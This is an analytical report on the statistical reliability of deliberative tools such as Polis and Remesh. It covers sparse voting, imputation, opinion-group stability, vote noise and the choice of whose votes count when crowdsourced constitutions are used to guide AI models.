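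The adjusted index can be high when a large group is stable but a small one isn't, and one unstable small group can make every GAC score unreliable. It therefore helps to measure each group's overlap too, which is the number of people in both the original group and the most similar new one, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a bootstrap sample includes 20 members of a small group, and the closest new group contains 16 of them and eight other people, the overlap is 16/28 = 0.57.

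### How few statements two people share

Software can measure how similar two people's opinions are only from statements on which both have voted. If each person votes on v of the m statements, chosen at random, the second will have voted on about v/m of the first person's v statements, so the two will have about v²/m statements in common.

In the US constitution project, participants cast about 38 votes each on 275 statements, so two participants would have voted on about five of the same statements. The overlap was also only about five in the Polis 2.0 study of Americans' views on AI. In Taiwan's Uber conversation, participants cast an average of 10.57 votes on 197 statements, which gives an overlap of about 0.6, and more than half of all pairs would have had no statement in common. The matrix that Polis grouped was denser than this, because the seven-vote minimum removed the lightest voters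 and, as Small and colleagues report, only 98 statements remained after moderation.

Votes on five statements are weak evidence about whether two people belong in the same group. Suppose there are two camps, and each statement has 80% support in one and 20% in the other. Two people from the same camp vote alike on a given statement with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Over five statements, there is about a 19% chance that they disagree more often than they agree. This assumes that every statement divides the camps. If both camps support a statement, as they often do in Polis, two people voting alike on it is almost no evidence that they belong to the same camp.

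Polis's routing concentrates votes on some statements, so two participants will have voted on more of the same statements than if votes fell at random. If a quarter of the constitution project's statements had received half the votes, two participants would have had about seven in common. But most of the extra overlap would have been on the statements that Polis prioritises, which tend to have high agreement.

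Polis also groups people more reliably than a comparison of individual pairs would suggest, because it uses everyone's votes to find the main directions of disagreement and then places each person by their own votes. If a third of statements divide the camps as above, a person with 38 votes has cast about 13 informative ones, and fewer than 1% of such people would mostly vote with the wrong camp. A person with seven votes has cast only about two informative ones. With two, 32% of people would split their votes between the camps and 4% would vote with the wrong camp both times.

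These figures assume that the statements that divide people are already known. The software has to estimate this from participants who voted on both statements in a pair, and in the constitution project only about 20 people had done so for a typical pair. That number is proportional to the square of the number of votes each person casts, so if participants cast half as many votes, an organiser would need four times as many participants to keep it the same.

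### Filling cells with averages

Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who voted on few statements towards the centre of the map. Polis corrects for this by scaling the position of someone who voted on Cₚ of C statements by √(C/Cₚ), but this only partly undoes the pull.

Suppose that with complete votes, one group would be centred at +1.5 and the other at −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Members of the first group who vote on a random quarter of the statements would land at 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 on average. The correction doubles this to 0.75, which is only half of the 1.5 they would average with complete votes.

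The correction also doubles the random variation in the positions of people who voted on a quarter of the statements, so their positions are at least as scattered as those of people who voted on every statement. With a boundary halfway between the groups, about 23% of the people who voted on a quarter would land on the wrong side, compared with about 7% of those who voted on everything.

Multiplying by C/Cₚ instead would restore the average distance to 1.5, but it would double the scatter again, so about 23% would still be on the wrong side. No scaling factor can add information that is missing from the votes. Small and colleagues tried C/Cₚ and found it too aggressive early in a conversation.

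Small and colleagues acknowledge that even the milder correction wrongly treats a person's votes as a random sample of the statements. Routing tends to show people the more divisive statements first. Votes on those statements may already place a person far from the centre, and the correction then moves that person too far out. They call their approach "somewhat ad hoc" and add that it makes no allowance for statements with few votes.

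In 2021, Small and colleagues also reported a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as ones the participant had voted on. In a conversation like the constitution project, where moderators removed 852 of 1,127 statements, someone with 38 votes would count as having cast 890. The correction would then be √(1,127/890) = 1.1 instead of √(275/38) = 2.7, which would leave people who had voted on few statements much closer to the centre. They said a later release would fix the bug.

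### Predicting individual votes

A statement's average ignores everything known about the person. Matrix factorisation uses their other votes. Revel and Pénigaud describe the version behind Community Notes, in which users of the social network X write fact-checking notes on posts and rate one another's notes. The model predicts user u's rating of note n as:

prediction = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here m is the overall average, iᵤ is the user's tendency to give favourable ratings, and iₙ is the note's general appeal. The last term measures how well the note matches the user's outlook. The software fits all these values to the existing ratings, then uses them to predict the missing ones.

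In a consultation, the model might have m = 0.6, iᵤ = 0.1 and iₙ = −0.1 for one person and statement. If the person's outlook is 0.5 and the statement's is 0.6, the prediction is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9, which suggests agreement. For a second person who differs only in having an outlook of −0.5, the prediction is 0.3. Filling both cells with the statement's average would have given both people the same value.

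*Representation with Incomplete Votes* used matrix factorisation to fill in missing Polis votes for its tests. Because the method assumes that a few underlying outlooks explain most opinions, it may exaggerate the divisions between groups. Revel and Pénigaud report two colleagues' observation that the Community Notes procedure seems to polarise users' estimated outlooks even if the ratings contain no polarisation. Opinion groups built on such estimates could be a product of the model.

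According to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), the 2023 version of Remesh combines a factor model with a language model to predict every participant's agreement with every response. The language model can use the wording of responses as well as votes. Revel and Pénigaud give the predictions' reported accuracy as 75% to 80%.

That figure is hard to judge without knowing how one-sided the votes were. If 85% of people agree with a statement, predicting "agree" for everyone is right 85% of the time. But if an organiser filled in every missing vote this way on a statement that 14% of participants had seen, agreement would appear to be 0.14 × 85% + 86% = 98%. With two groups, calculating GAC from the completed votes would raise it from 0.72 to 0.96.

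Filling the empty cells at random, with an 85% chance of "agree" in each, would keep the overall agreement rate at about 85%. This method is less accurate, since only 74.5% of its predictions would be right, but it gives a better picture of the participants as a whole.

*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) found this conflict in real models. The study used four consultations in 22 languages, with more than 90,000 participants and a million votes, about 11 per person. Models with similar accuracy on individual votes differed substantially in how well they preserved patterns of consensus, conflict and minority support. Organisers should therefore ask suppliers how their predictions affect those patterns, as well as how often the predictions are right.

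Using a language model to predict votes from demographic traits alone is much less reliable. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which models simulating sociological surveys gave the right individual answer only 30% to 40% of the time. The study, which reconstructs how people vote in elections, argues that totals can still be accurate if the individual errors are sufficiently uncorrelated. That argument does not apply to opinion groups, because each participant is assigned to a group individually and the errors do not cancel out. Elections are also among the most discussed topics online, whereas in a consultation the model may have to predict votes on a statement that a participant has just written.

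Errors can also be concentrated in particular groups. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) asked language models to predict legislators' votes from descriptions of them. The best model predicted too many votes in favour and far too few abstentions. All the models were most accurate for centre-left and progressive groups and least accurate for those at the edges of the political spectrum. Members of parliament are not the public, but a similar bias in a consultation would be serious. If a model estimated a small group's agreement at 70% when it was really 50%, and the large group's agreement stayed at 85%, GAC would rise from 0.43 to 0.60.

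### Filling the cells many times

Even a good prediction is uncertain, and a single completed matrix does not show this uncertainty. Multiple imputation fills the empty cells several times, each time drawing from the range of plausible values. The analyst groups the participants in every completed matrix, then looks for a combined grouping that disagrees with the separate ones on as few pairs of participants as possible. Two people who are together in 48 of 50 versions would normally stay together in the combined grouping, but if they are together in only 26, their votes are not enough to determine whether they belong in the same group.

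Audigier and Niang (2020), in *Clustering with missing data*, use this method to separate two sources of instability. To measure the effect of sampling, they draw pairs of bootstrap samples from each completed matrix. They find group centres in each sample, assign the original participants to the nearest centre, and calculate the share of pairs of participants on which the two resulting groupings disagree. To measure the effect of missing data, they count disagreements between the groupings from different completed matrices. They add the two averages.

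They tested the method on artificial data with ten variables and two groups of equal size. The groups differed by two standard deviations on each of five variables. The table shows results with a random half of the values missing, using the imputation method whose assumptions were closest to how they generated the data.

| Participants | Instability from sampling | Instability from missing data | Total | Total with complete data |
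|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Two unrelated divisions into equal halves would disagree on about half of all pairs, so 0.37 is closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Quadrupling the number of participants removed about three quarters of the instability from sampling but only a third of the instability from missing data, so recruiting more people is a poor substitute for getting more votes from each participant.

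An analyst who filled the cells only once would have measured an instability of 0.04 with 200 participants, because there would have been no second completed matrix to compare. Polis also fills each cell once, so bootstrapping its completed matrix would likewise understate the instability. Multiple imputation captures more of the uncertainty, but its results still depend on the model that generates the values. Audigier and Niang also assume that the recorded data account for any pattern in what is missing, which may be untrue if people leave a conversation because of opinions they never expressed.

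### Attributing votes to people who never cast them

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) objects to imputation on democratic grounds because it attributes to participants attitudes they never explicitly agreed to. Ordinary polls also draw conclusions about people who did not answer, but they estimate a total without assigning an answer to any particular person.

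How serious the objection is depends on how the organiser uses the filled cells. Polis uses them to draw the map and form groups, but calculates agreement rates from real votes only. A participant's imputed votes can therefore put them in the wrong group without making them appear to support a statement. Remesh uses predicted votes to estimate how much each segment of participants agrees with each response, so its reported support includes predictions.

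An organiser who avoids imputation by using only participants with complete votes would have almost nobody left in an open-ended conversation, and those who remained would be unusually persistent. A reasonable compromise is to use predictions to choose which questions to ask next, and to report support from real votes. The organiser could also show participants a few of their predicted votes and let them correct the mistakes, which would respect their right to answer for themselves and directly test the predictions' accuracy.

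Grossi also argues that nobody can replicate a language model's calculations in practice, so an organiser cannot fully justify the output to a participant who disputes it. Averages are crude, but a participant can check them with a calculator.

Grossi questions the use of principal component analysis and k-means, as well as the filling of cells. Principal component analysis was not designed for votes that take only two values. K-means keeps the total distance from people to their group centres low, but it may leave some people far from the centre of the group that is supposed to describe them. He points to newer methods that seek a fairer grouping, though these would not necessarily give more stable groups.

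### Recomputing Polis's groups

Gelauff tested how much the groups Polis reports depend on its starting point and on the order of events. He first ran 180 conversations from six random starts for the first round of principal component analysis. The results were identical in 97.8% of cases. This is reassuring about the software, but it is weak evidence about the participants, because principal component analysis normally finds the same directions wherever it starts.

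The second test was less reassuring. Because each Polis update starts from the previous one, Gelauff took the final votes from 112 conversations and recomputed the number of groups without this history, keeping the other settings the same. The number of groups changed in 42 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in nine.

| Number of groups | Conversations, as reported by Polis | Conversations, as recomputed |
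|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The reported numbers cover 114 conversations, two more than Gelauff could recompute. He does not claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct. Still, the same votes can lead to different numbers of groups depending on what happened earlier, and a reader who sees only the final report cannot tell whether this happened. In the other 70 conversations, the number of groups was the same, but their members may still differ.

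Outsiders cannot check who belongs to each group by repeating the original calculation, because the exported files contain the final state but not the earlier ones. Gelauff could not recover the reported groups in any meaningful way. He recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting closes. They need to leave out rejected statements, whose votes remain in the exported files, and check how votes are coded, since Polis's database stores "agree" as −1 but the export uses +1. Mixing up the two would not change the groups, but it would turn every consensus for a statement into a consensus against it.

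### When there are no groups to find

Polis sets a minimum of two groups and a maximum of five, and only the minimum affected the results in Gelauff's conversations. Three quarters of the reports showed two groups, and some of those conversations may have had no distinct groups at all.

The silhouette score, which the Computational Democracy Project describes as a measure of how well the grouping explains the data, does not reliably show whether participants form separate groups. If participants are spread evenly along a line from one extreme to the other, dividing them at the midpoint gives an average silhouette score of about 0.63. That looks like evidence of two camps, although people just either side of the midpoint have almost identical opinions.

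Stability also does not prove that groups are real. If opinions lie along a line, a fresh sample would again split near the middle, and nearly everyone would land in the same half as before. The division would be a reproducible summary of a range of opinion, like dividing people into a taller half and a shorter half. It would be misleading only if the organiser described the halves as two distinct communities.

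If opinions instead form a round cloud with no dominant direction, k-means can cut it at almost any angle, and the groups will vary widely between samples. Instability is therefore good evidence against distinct groups, but even stable groups may not be distinct. To test whether they are, the organiser can look for a gap on the map, or generate artificial votes from a population without groups and check whether the real data score clearly higher. Both checks should use participants with many votes, since those with few votes near the centre can fill a real gap.

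### How the number of groups changes GAC

More groups usually mean lower GAC scores, as the table shows. It ignores smoothing.

| Number of groups | GAC if 85% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group for a GAC of 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 94% |

Apart from smoothing, splitting a group cannot raise a statement's GAC, because the original group's rate lies between the rates of its two parts, and the product of those two rates cannot exceed the lower one. A fixed cut-off therefore becomes harder to pass whenever the software reports another group.

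This would not by itself have changed the public's constitution for Claude. The researchers wanted a fixed number of ideas, so if every score had fallen equally, they would have lowered the cut-off too. The constitution's content would have changed only if the ranking of the statements had changed, which can also happen when a group splits.

Suppose 80% of people agree with statement X, however they are grouped. Statement Y has 90% agreement in Group A and 75% in Group B, but Group B consists of two equal parts, one with 100% agreement and the other with 50%. If statements are ranked by the product of the groups' agreement rates, Y ranks higher with two groups, by 0.675 to 0.64. If the software separates the two parts of Group B, X ranks higher, by 0.51 to 0.45.

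The new order is better if the part with 50% agreement is a real minority whose objections were hidden within the larger group. If sparse votes produced the split by chance, Y loses its place without good reason. The geometric mean of the agreement rates (the square root of GAC for two groups, the cube root for three) would put scores from different conversations on the same scale. It would not prevent such changes of order, so organisers should also check which statements stay near the top with two, three, four and five groups.

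### How many participants stable groups need

Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. They offer this as practical guidance on when the method works at all, not as a tested threshold for stability. The simulation by Audigier and Niang comes closer to such a test, but it used at most 200 participants, ten variables and one fixed distance between the groups. No more than half of its values were missing, compared with at least 86% in the constitution project. There appears to be no tested minimum for votes like those in Polis.

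There is probably no single minimum number of participants for stable groups, because the number depends heavily on how far apart the groups are. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by g in their support for each of two statements, and average support is 50%. The correlation between votes on the two statements is then g². Its standard error with n people is roughly 1/√n, so the correlation reaches twice its standard error at about 4/g⁴ people.

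If the camps' support is 80% and 20%, the gap is 0.6 and about 31 people must vote on both statements. If it is 60% and 40%, the gap is 0.2, one third as wide, and the number rises to 2,500, or 81 times as many. Polis combines evidence from many pairs of statements, so it can work with far fewer people than a single pair would require. But narrower gaps still require many more people, so a number of participants that is ample for a dispute between taxi drivers and Uber drivers may be far too small for mild differences over how a chatbot should behave.

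Adding participants can make the estimates of the groups' positions precise, but individual membership will still be uncertain. If two groups' centres are two standard deviations apart on the map, about 16% of people will be on the wrong side of the boundary, however many take part. At four standard deviations, the figure is about 2%. Only more votes from each person, or statements that divide the groups more clearly, would reduce these errors.

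Organisers can therefore learn more from testing their own conversation than from a general rule. With the constitution project's published votes, for example, anyone could draw 200 bootstrap samples of participants and, for each sample, fill in the missing votes again, regroup the participants and recalculate GAC. The most useful result would be how often each statement was still selected. The case for including a principle selected in 195 of the 200 runs would be much stronger than for one selected in 110, even if their original scores were the same.

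## Whether the same people would vote the same way again

Drawing bootstrap samples from the constitution project's data would change which participants are counted but not how they voted, so it could not show whether someone who pressed "agree" in 2023 would have done so again a week later. If people voted again, individual answers might change, and so might the total across all participants. A new process with new people might also arrive at different principles. Many people may change their answers while the total hardly changes, and two samples with the same opinions may still write different statements.

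Test-retest reliability is the degree to which the same people give the same answers when nothing relevant has changed. Survey researchers usually measure it by asking people the same questions twice.

### Converse and Achen

The political scientist Philip Converse raised the problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using surveys of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people's answers changed between surveys. Answers four years apart differed about as much as answers two years apart, whereas they would have differed more if people had gradually changed their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random because they had no real opinion.

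Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the same pattern would appear if people had stable opinions but vague questions made their answers imprecise. Once he allowed for this error, the underlying opinions looked much more stable. Well-informed people's answers contained nearly as much error as other people's, which suggested that the error came more from the questions than from the respondents.

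Suppose an issue divides the public evenly, and 70% of people give the same answer twice. On Converse's account, 40% might have firm opinions while the other 60% answer at random, and half of them repeat their answer by chance. On Achen's, everyone might have a firm opinion but misreport it 18% of the time, which also gives 70% agreement (0.816² + 0.184² = 0.70). Asking twice cannot distinguish the two accounts, but asking ten times can, because about 40% of people would give the same answer every time on Converse's account and about 13% on Achen's.

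The remedy depends on the explanation. If people have no opinion, the organiser should inform them first or encourage them to pass. In Gelauff's data, though, the median participant passed on only 9.5% of statements, and at least a quarter of participants never passed. If the wording is at fault, the organiser should rewrite the statements. Poor wording is a serious concern in Polis, where members of the public write most of the statements. One statement that both groups supported in the Polis 2.0 study was that regulation is needed to prevent misuse, protect privacy and ensure ethical development. Someone who wanted only two of the three could reasonably vote either way on different days.

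### Repeated choices about kidney patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same moral questions up to 20 times. Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, capacity to work after the transplant, and obesity. Participants could attend ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

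The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. For each repeated choice, they measured consistency as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person picked more often. People were at least 99% consistent on three choices where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% consistent on three contested ones. The smaller study, with 19 people, found 90% consistency on its one contested choice. The abstract reports 10% to 18% instability on contested choices, but these results imply 10% to 14%.

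This measure makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Some people wavered much more than others, and accounting for this lowers the average rate of differing answers on the contested choices to between 17% and 20%.

On each contested choice, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time, while three or four picked their usual patient less than 60% of the time. If everyone had wavered at the same rate, fewer than ten people would have given the same answer every time. This favours Converse's division between steady and unsteady people. But those who wavered on hard choices almost never did so on easy ones, so they did have opinions about who should get a kidney.

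People seem to have wavered when a choice was close. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that answers were less consistent when the two patients' weighted totals were similar. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not explain the reversals. On one contested choice, the departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the other answers.

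Gelauff found a similar hesitation in Polis, where people took 10.1% longer to vote against the majority than with it. If hesitation there too means that people were nearly undecided, they may be least likely to repeat their votes against popular statements.

The kidney results are only a rough guide to Polis. Participants had to choose one patient and could not pass, and laypeople may think differently about imaginary transplants than about rules for a chatbot. Only 29 of the 82 recruits answered everything, and those who did may be more careful than most.

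### Wavering or a change of mind

A person who reverses a vote may have reconsidered, which is often what an organiser hopes for. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) discusses a survey that most respondents answered again after ten days. It treats the match between the two sets of answers as a lower limit on reliability, because some people really had changed their minds.

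Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate moral change from noise in a larger kidney study. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that about half of the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers better evidence of their views. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading everything, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. The researchers conclude that it is hard to tell which explanation applies to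 any one person from repeated choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

An organiser can separate wavering from changes of mind more easily for a whole group than for one person, by repeating some statements within a session and again later. Suppose 18% of answers differ within a session, when people have had little time to reconsider, and 26% differ after a month. If c is the share of people who have changed their minds, then 0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c = 0.26, so c is 12.5%. This assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they do, the within-session figure understates how much they waver.

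Discussion can also move a total in one direction, which random changes in people's answers rarely do. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes asking participants, before and after online discussions, whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose after every discussion. The discussions may have persuaded people, but participants who had just contributed insights also had a reason to call them useful. A comparison group that answered twice without a discussion in between would help separate these effects.

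### Asking again about AI

In 2023, the original PRISM study asked 1,500 people to describe in a few sentences how they wanted AI to behave. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 530 of them again about 22 months later, and 488 (92%) said their earlier answer still held.

However, the researchers showed people their earlier answers first, and agreeing with one's own words is easier than producing them again. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the original descriptions, treats them as "top of mind" preferences, probably influenced by what people had recently seen in the media. The same person might write about privacy one month and misinformation the next, and still endorse both. In a consensus process, people might therefore vote the same way again but propose different statements. The 530 who returned may also have had more settled views than the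 970 who did not.

PRISM participants also rated chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in which one person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. These cases show that one person's scores for the same response can differ widely, but not how often this happens, because the researchers looked only for pairs of scores at least 15 points apart.

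### What wavering does to the scores

If a share e of votes come out as the opposite of the voter's real opinion, and a share p of people really agree, then:

measured agreement = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If one vote in ten is flipped, true agreement of 90% appears as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Group-aware consensus (GAC) across two such groups then falls from 0.81 to 0.67. The table ignores smoothing.

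| True agreement in each of two groups | Measured agreement | True GAC | Measured GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 85% | 78% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Flipped votes pull every agreement rate towards 50%, because more votes flip away from the majority answer than towards it. More voters would not correct this, since the new votes would contain the same share of errors. A statement would need about 94% true agreement in each group, instead of 85%, to reach the 0.723 cut-off for the public's constitution with this much noise.

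A flip rate of 10% is probably too high for very popular statements, given how consistent people were on the easy kidney choices. With a 1% flip rate, true agreement of 90% would appear as 89%, and GAC would be 0.80.

Noise that lowered all the top scores equally would not have changed the constitution, because the cut-off would have fallen with them. Unequal noise matters more because it can change the ranking. Suppose 92% of people really agree with a vague statement but misreport their view 15% of the time, while 85% agree with a clear one and misreport it 5% of the time. Measured agreement is 79% for the vague statement and 82% for the clear one, so the less popular statement ranks higher. Editing statements carefully before the vote would prevent some of these errors.

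Even equal noise can change a GAC ranking in favor of statements with lopsided support. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 40% in the other has a true GAC of 0.380, slightly lower than the 0.384 for a statement with 62% agreement in both. If one vote in ten flips, the lopsided statement ranks higher, with a GAC of 0.361 compared with 0.355.

An organiser who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula. With a flip rate of 10%, measured agreement of 82% is corrected to (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 90%. The correction also divides the margin of error by 0.8, making it 25% larger, so 100 noisy votes give about the same precision as 64 votes that needed no correction. A small retest can provide an estimate of the flip rate, since 200 people voting again on 20 statements would supply 4,000 pairs of answers.

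### When totals repeat although people do not

Individual reversals mostly cancel out in a large group. If 1,000 people voted twice on a statement, with a 10% chance of misreporting their view each time, 18% would give different answers, but the share who agree would typically move by only 1.3 percentage points. In an opinion group with 20 voters, it would typically move by 9.5 points. GAC can therefore be unstable even when overall agreement is stable.

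Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether totals repeat, but they argue that unstable answers make one narrow lead hard to trust. On that contested choice, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A. However, changes of answer that are equally likely in both directions would shrink a real lead without reversing it. The small sample is a better reason for doubt, because with 52 people the margin of error is about 14 points.

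A survey on AI regulation supports the view that careless answers often make overall preferences look weaker without reversing them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check. Among the 8,631 who passed, the results were substantively the same, but preferences were slightly stronger. Noise would produce this pattern because it pulls results towards the middle.

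Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. Some people press "agree" in response to any statement, and a news story can change many people's answers at once. If a deepfake scandal broke on the day voting opened, support for labelling AI images might rise by ten points and fall back a month later. A retest the next day would give nearly the same total, and only a vote held well before or after the scandal would reveal the effect.

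Noise also makes opinion groups harder to find. If 80% of one camp and 20% of the other truly support the dividing statements, flipping one vote in ten narrows the measured gap from 60 points to 48. A rough rule puts the number of people who must vote on both statements in a pair at 4/g⁴, where g is the gap as a fraction, so that number rises from 31 to 75.

### The cost of correcting every vote

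Lindeboom and colleagues also proved how many votes are needed to choose statements that cover as many participants as possible when some votes are wrong. The number needed does not depend on the number of participants if votes are missing but accurate, but with inaccurate votes it grows at least in proportion to the number of participants times the number of statements, even though the proof assumes that everyone votes on every statement.

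One method asks each participant the same question several times to compensate for errors. For the Uber consultation, with 1,921 participants and 197 statements, the proof requires 32 repetitions of each question if one answer in ten is wrong. That would be about 12 million votes, whereas the participants actually cast about 20,000.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of inaccuracy, because the result for inaccurate votes requires the best guarantee a fast algorithm can offer, while the result for missing votes only requires coming close to it. The proof also assumes that a person's repeated errors are independent, but someone who misreads a badly worded statement will probably misread it every time. Most people would also leave long before being asked about the same statement 32 times.

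The algorithms performed much better in tests on Polis and artificial datasets. When every vote was present but one in ten was wrong, they covered 95% to 97% as many participants as with accurate votes. When each person also answered only one set of 20 statements, coverage fell to 70% to 80% of that level. Five sets per person raised it to 85% to 95%. Missing and wrong votes together therefore reduce coverage more than either does alone, and most Polis conversations have both.

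### Why Polis records say little about this

Polis does not ask anyone to vote on the same statement twice. Gelauff could identify 8.5% of participants as returning for a second session, after a median gap of 15 hours. They came back to statements they had not yet voted on, so their second sessions are not retests of their earlier votes.

When someone submits a statement, Polis automatically records an "agree" vote for them, which also makes it harder to tell whether people would vote the same way again. If they later disagreed with their own statement, that would not show a changed answer, because they never cast the first vote themselves. Gelauff could predict the author's real view for 6,980 of 14,105 statements, and the prediction was negative for 18.5% of those.

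That percentage comes from predictions, some of which are surely wrong, and is not a reversal rate. For comparison, Gelauff also predicted each author's support for the next statement they voted on. Predicted support for their own statements was only slightly higher, by 0.078 on his scale. Either many authors post views they do not hold, or the method often misses why their own statements appeal to them. One automatic vote can move the agreement rate of a statement with ten votes by ten points, but it hardly affects a statement with 79 votes.

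Comparing each person's votes on near-duplicate statements could partly substitute for a retest. Organisers cannot edit a statement, so they sometimes reject it and post a corrected version. Votes on the rejected version remain in the exported files, so a researcher could compare the votes of people who voted on both. The constitution project's ten statements on objectivity and bias could be compared in the same way. They form 45 pairs, and about 20 people voted on both statements in a typical pair, so they might yield about 900 comparisons. Some people would vote differently because the wording differs, so the result would be an upper limit on how much people wavered.

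### Repeating the process with new people

A new sample can write its own document, but much more often it judges a finished one. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes three projects that produced policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. In each, 200 to 300 Americans first discussed the topic. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the organisers chose 7 to 15 of them. Experts and participants in a second public discussion then refined the text.

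Finally, the organisers recruited another sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on each policy. Support was 75% for the policy on medical advice, 78% for vaccines and 81% for wars and conflicts. No demographic group's support fell below 70%. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%.

Testing a policy on a new sample guards against the winner's curse. The description does not say whether the organisers excluded people from earlier rounds, but a few repeat participants among 1,000 would make little difference. How the organisers asked may have mattered more, since support for each policy rose after people had voted on its clauses one by one.

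These results show that other Americans would accept the policies, but not that they would have written the same ones. If 100 possible principles all have 80% support, any 40 of them would make a popular document, but two processes that each picked 40 at random would share only 16 on average. The three runs of the method did not test this, because each had a different topic.

Sampling error alone would make two constitutions differ. In the earlier calculation, with 70 voters per group, a statement with 85% true agreement in each group had a 37% chance of reaching the cut-off. Two independent votes on whether to include it would therefore give different results 47% of the time, compared with 13% for a statement with 90% true agreement. These figures assume that both processes start with the same statements. In a full repeat, new participants would write new statements, and new moderators might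 reject different ones and merge the rest differently.

American exercises on AI overlap in broad themes. The constitution's participants repeatedly asked for objective, unbiased answers. Under the policy on wars and conflicts, an assistant should not produce misinformation, and Kroner Dale and colleagues report that both opinion groups in the Polis 2.0 study worried about telling truth from fiction. Both groups also supported teaching children to think critically and holding AI developers to account, but the study's questions were about AI in general, so these views are not rules for a chatbot. Agreement on such broad themes is weak evidence that a process would produce the same results again, since almost any group would probably say they want accurate information.

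None of these projects fully repeats another, because they asked different questions, recruited people differently and used different rules to select the results. The constitution project also screened participants for an interest in generative AI. Putting its 275 statements to a new sample would at least show whether the scores repeat, without variation from new statements and moderators.

An organiser could run the whole process twice within one project by randomly dividing the participants between two separate conversations, each with its own moderators. For the constitution, that would have meant 501 people in each. Half as many people would probably write about half as many statements, so each statement would still receive roughly as many votes as in a single conversation. The organiser could then count how many principles appear in both resulting documents and ask all 1,002 participants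 to vote on those that appear in only one.

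## From a national sample to a worldwide user base

Even if two American samples wrote identical constitutions, people in other countries might have written a different one. AI companies usually offer the same chatbot in many countries. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, more than three times the population of the United States, so most of them must live outside it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is "not globally representative" and that the public's constitution for Claude is unlikely to reflect the views of other populations. They trained only a research model on it. If a company applied such a document to a worldwide product, most of its users would be subject to rules they had no part in choosing.

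### Whose votes should count

An organiser who wants rules for the whole world still has to choose a target population. It could be all adults, current users, or everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to a chatbot.

Suppose there are three countries. In Country B, government offices use the chatbot to handle applications, so it affects nearly everyone.

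| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 million | 15 million | 25 million |
| Current users | 6 million | 3 million | 1 million |
| People affected | 8 million | 14 million | 3 million |

Three statements are candidates for one place in a constitution. Each has 90% support in a different country and 50% in the other two. Changing each country's share of the target population can change which statement wins, even if the votes within each country stay the same.

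| Statement | All adults | Current users | Everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (90% in Country A) | 58% | **74%** | 63% |
| Y (90% in Country B) | 62% | 62% | **72%** |
| Z (90% in Country C) | **70%** | 54% | 55% |

Current users know the product and are affected by its answers, but rules that suit them may put off people who would otherwise join. Counting all adults includes these potential users, along with many people the system may never reach. Counting everyone affected seems fairest, but no census records who they are, so an organiser could not check whether a sample represents them.

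In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) treat weighting every person in the world equally as a defensible default. They note that a survey on AI governance might reasonably weight countries by AI capability or regulatory influence instead. That would favour the countries that already have the most power over how AI is governed.

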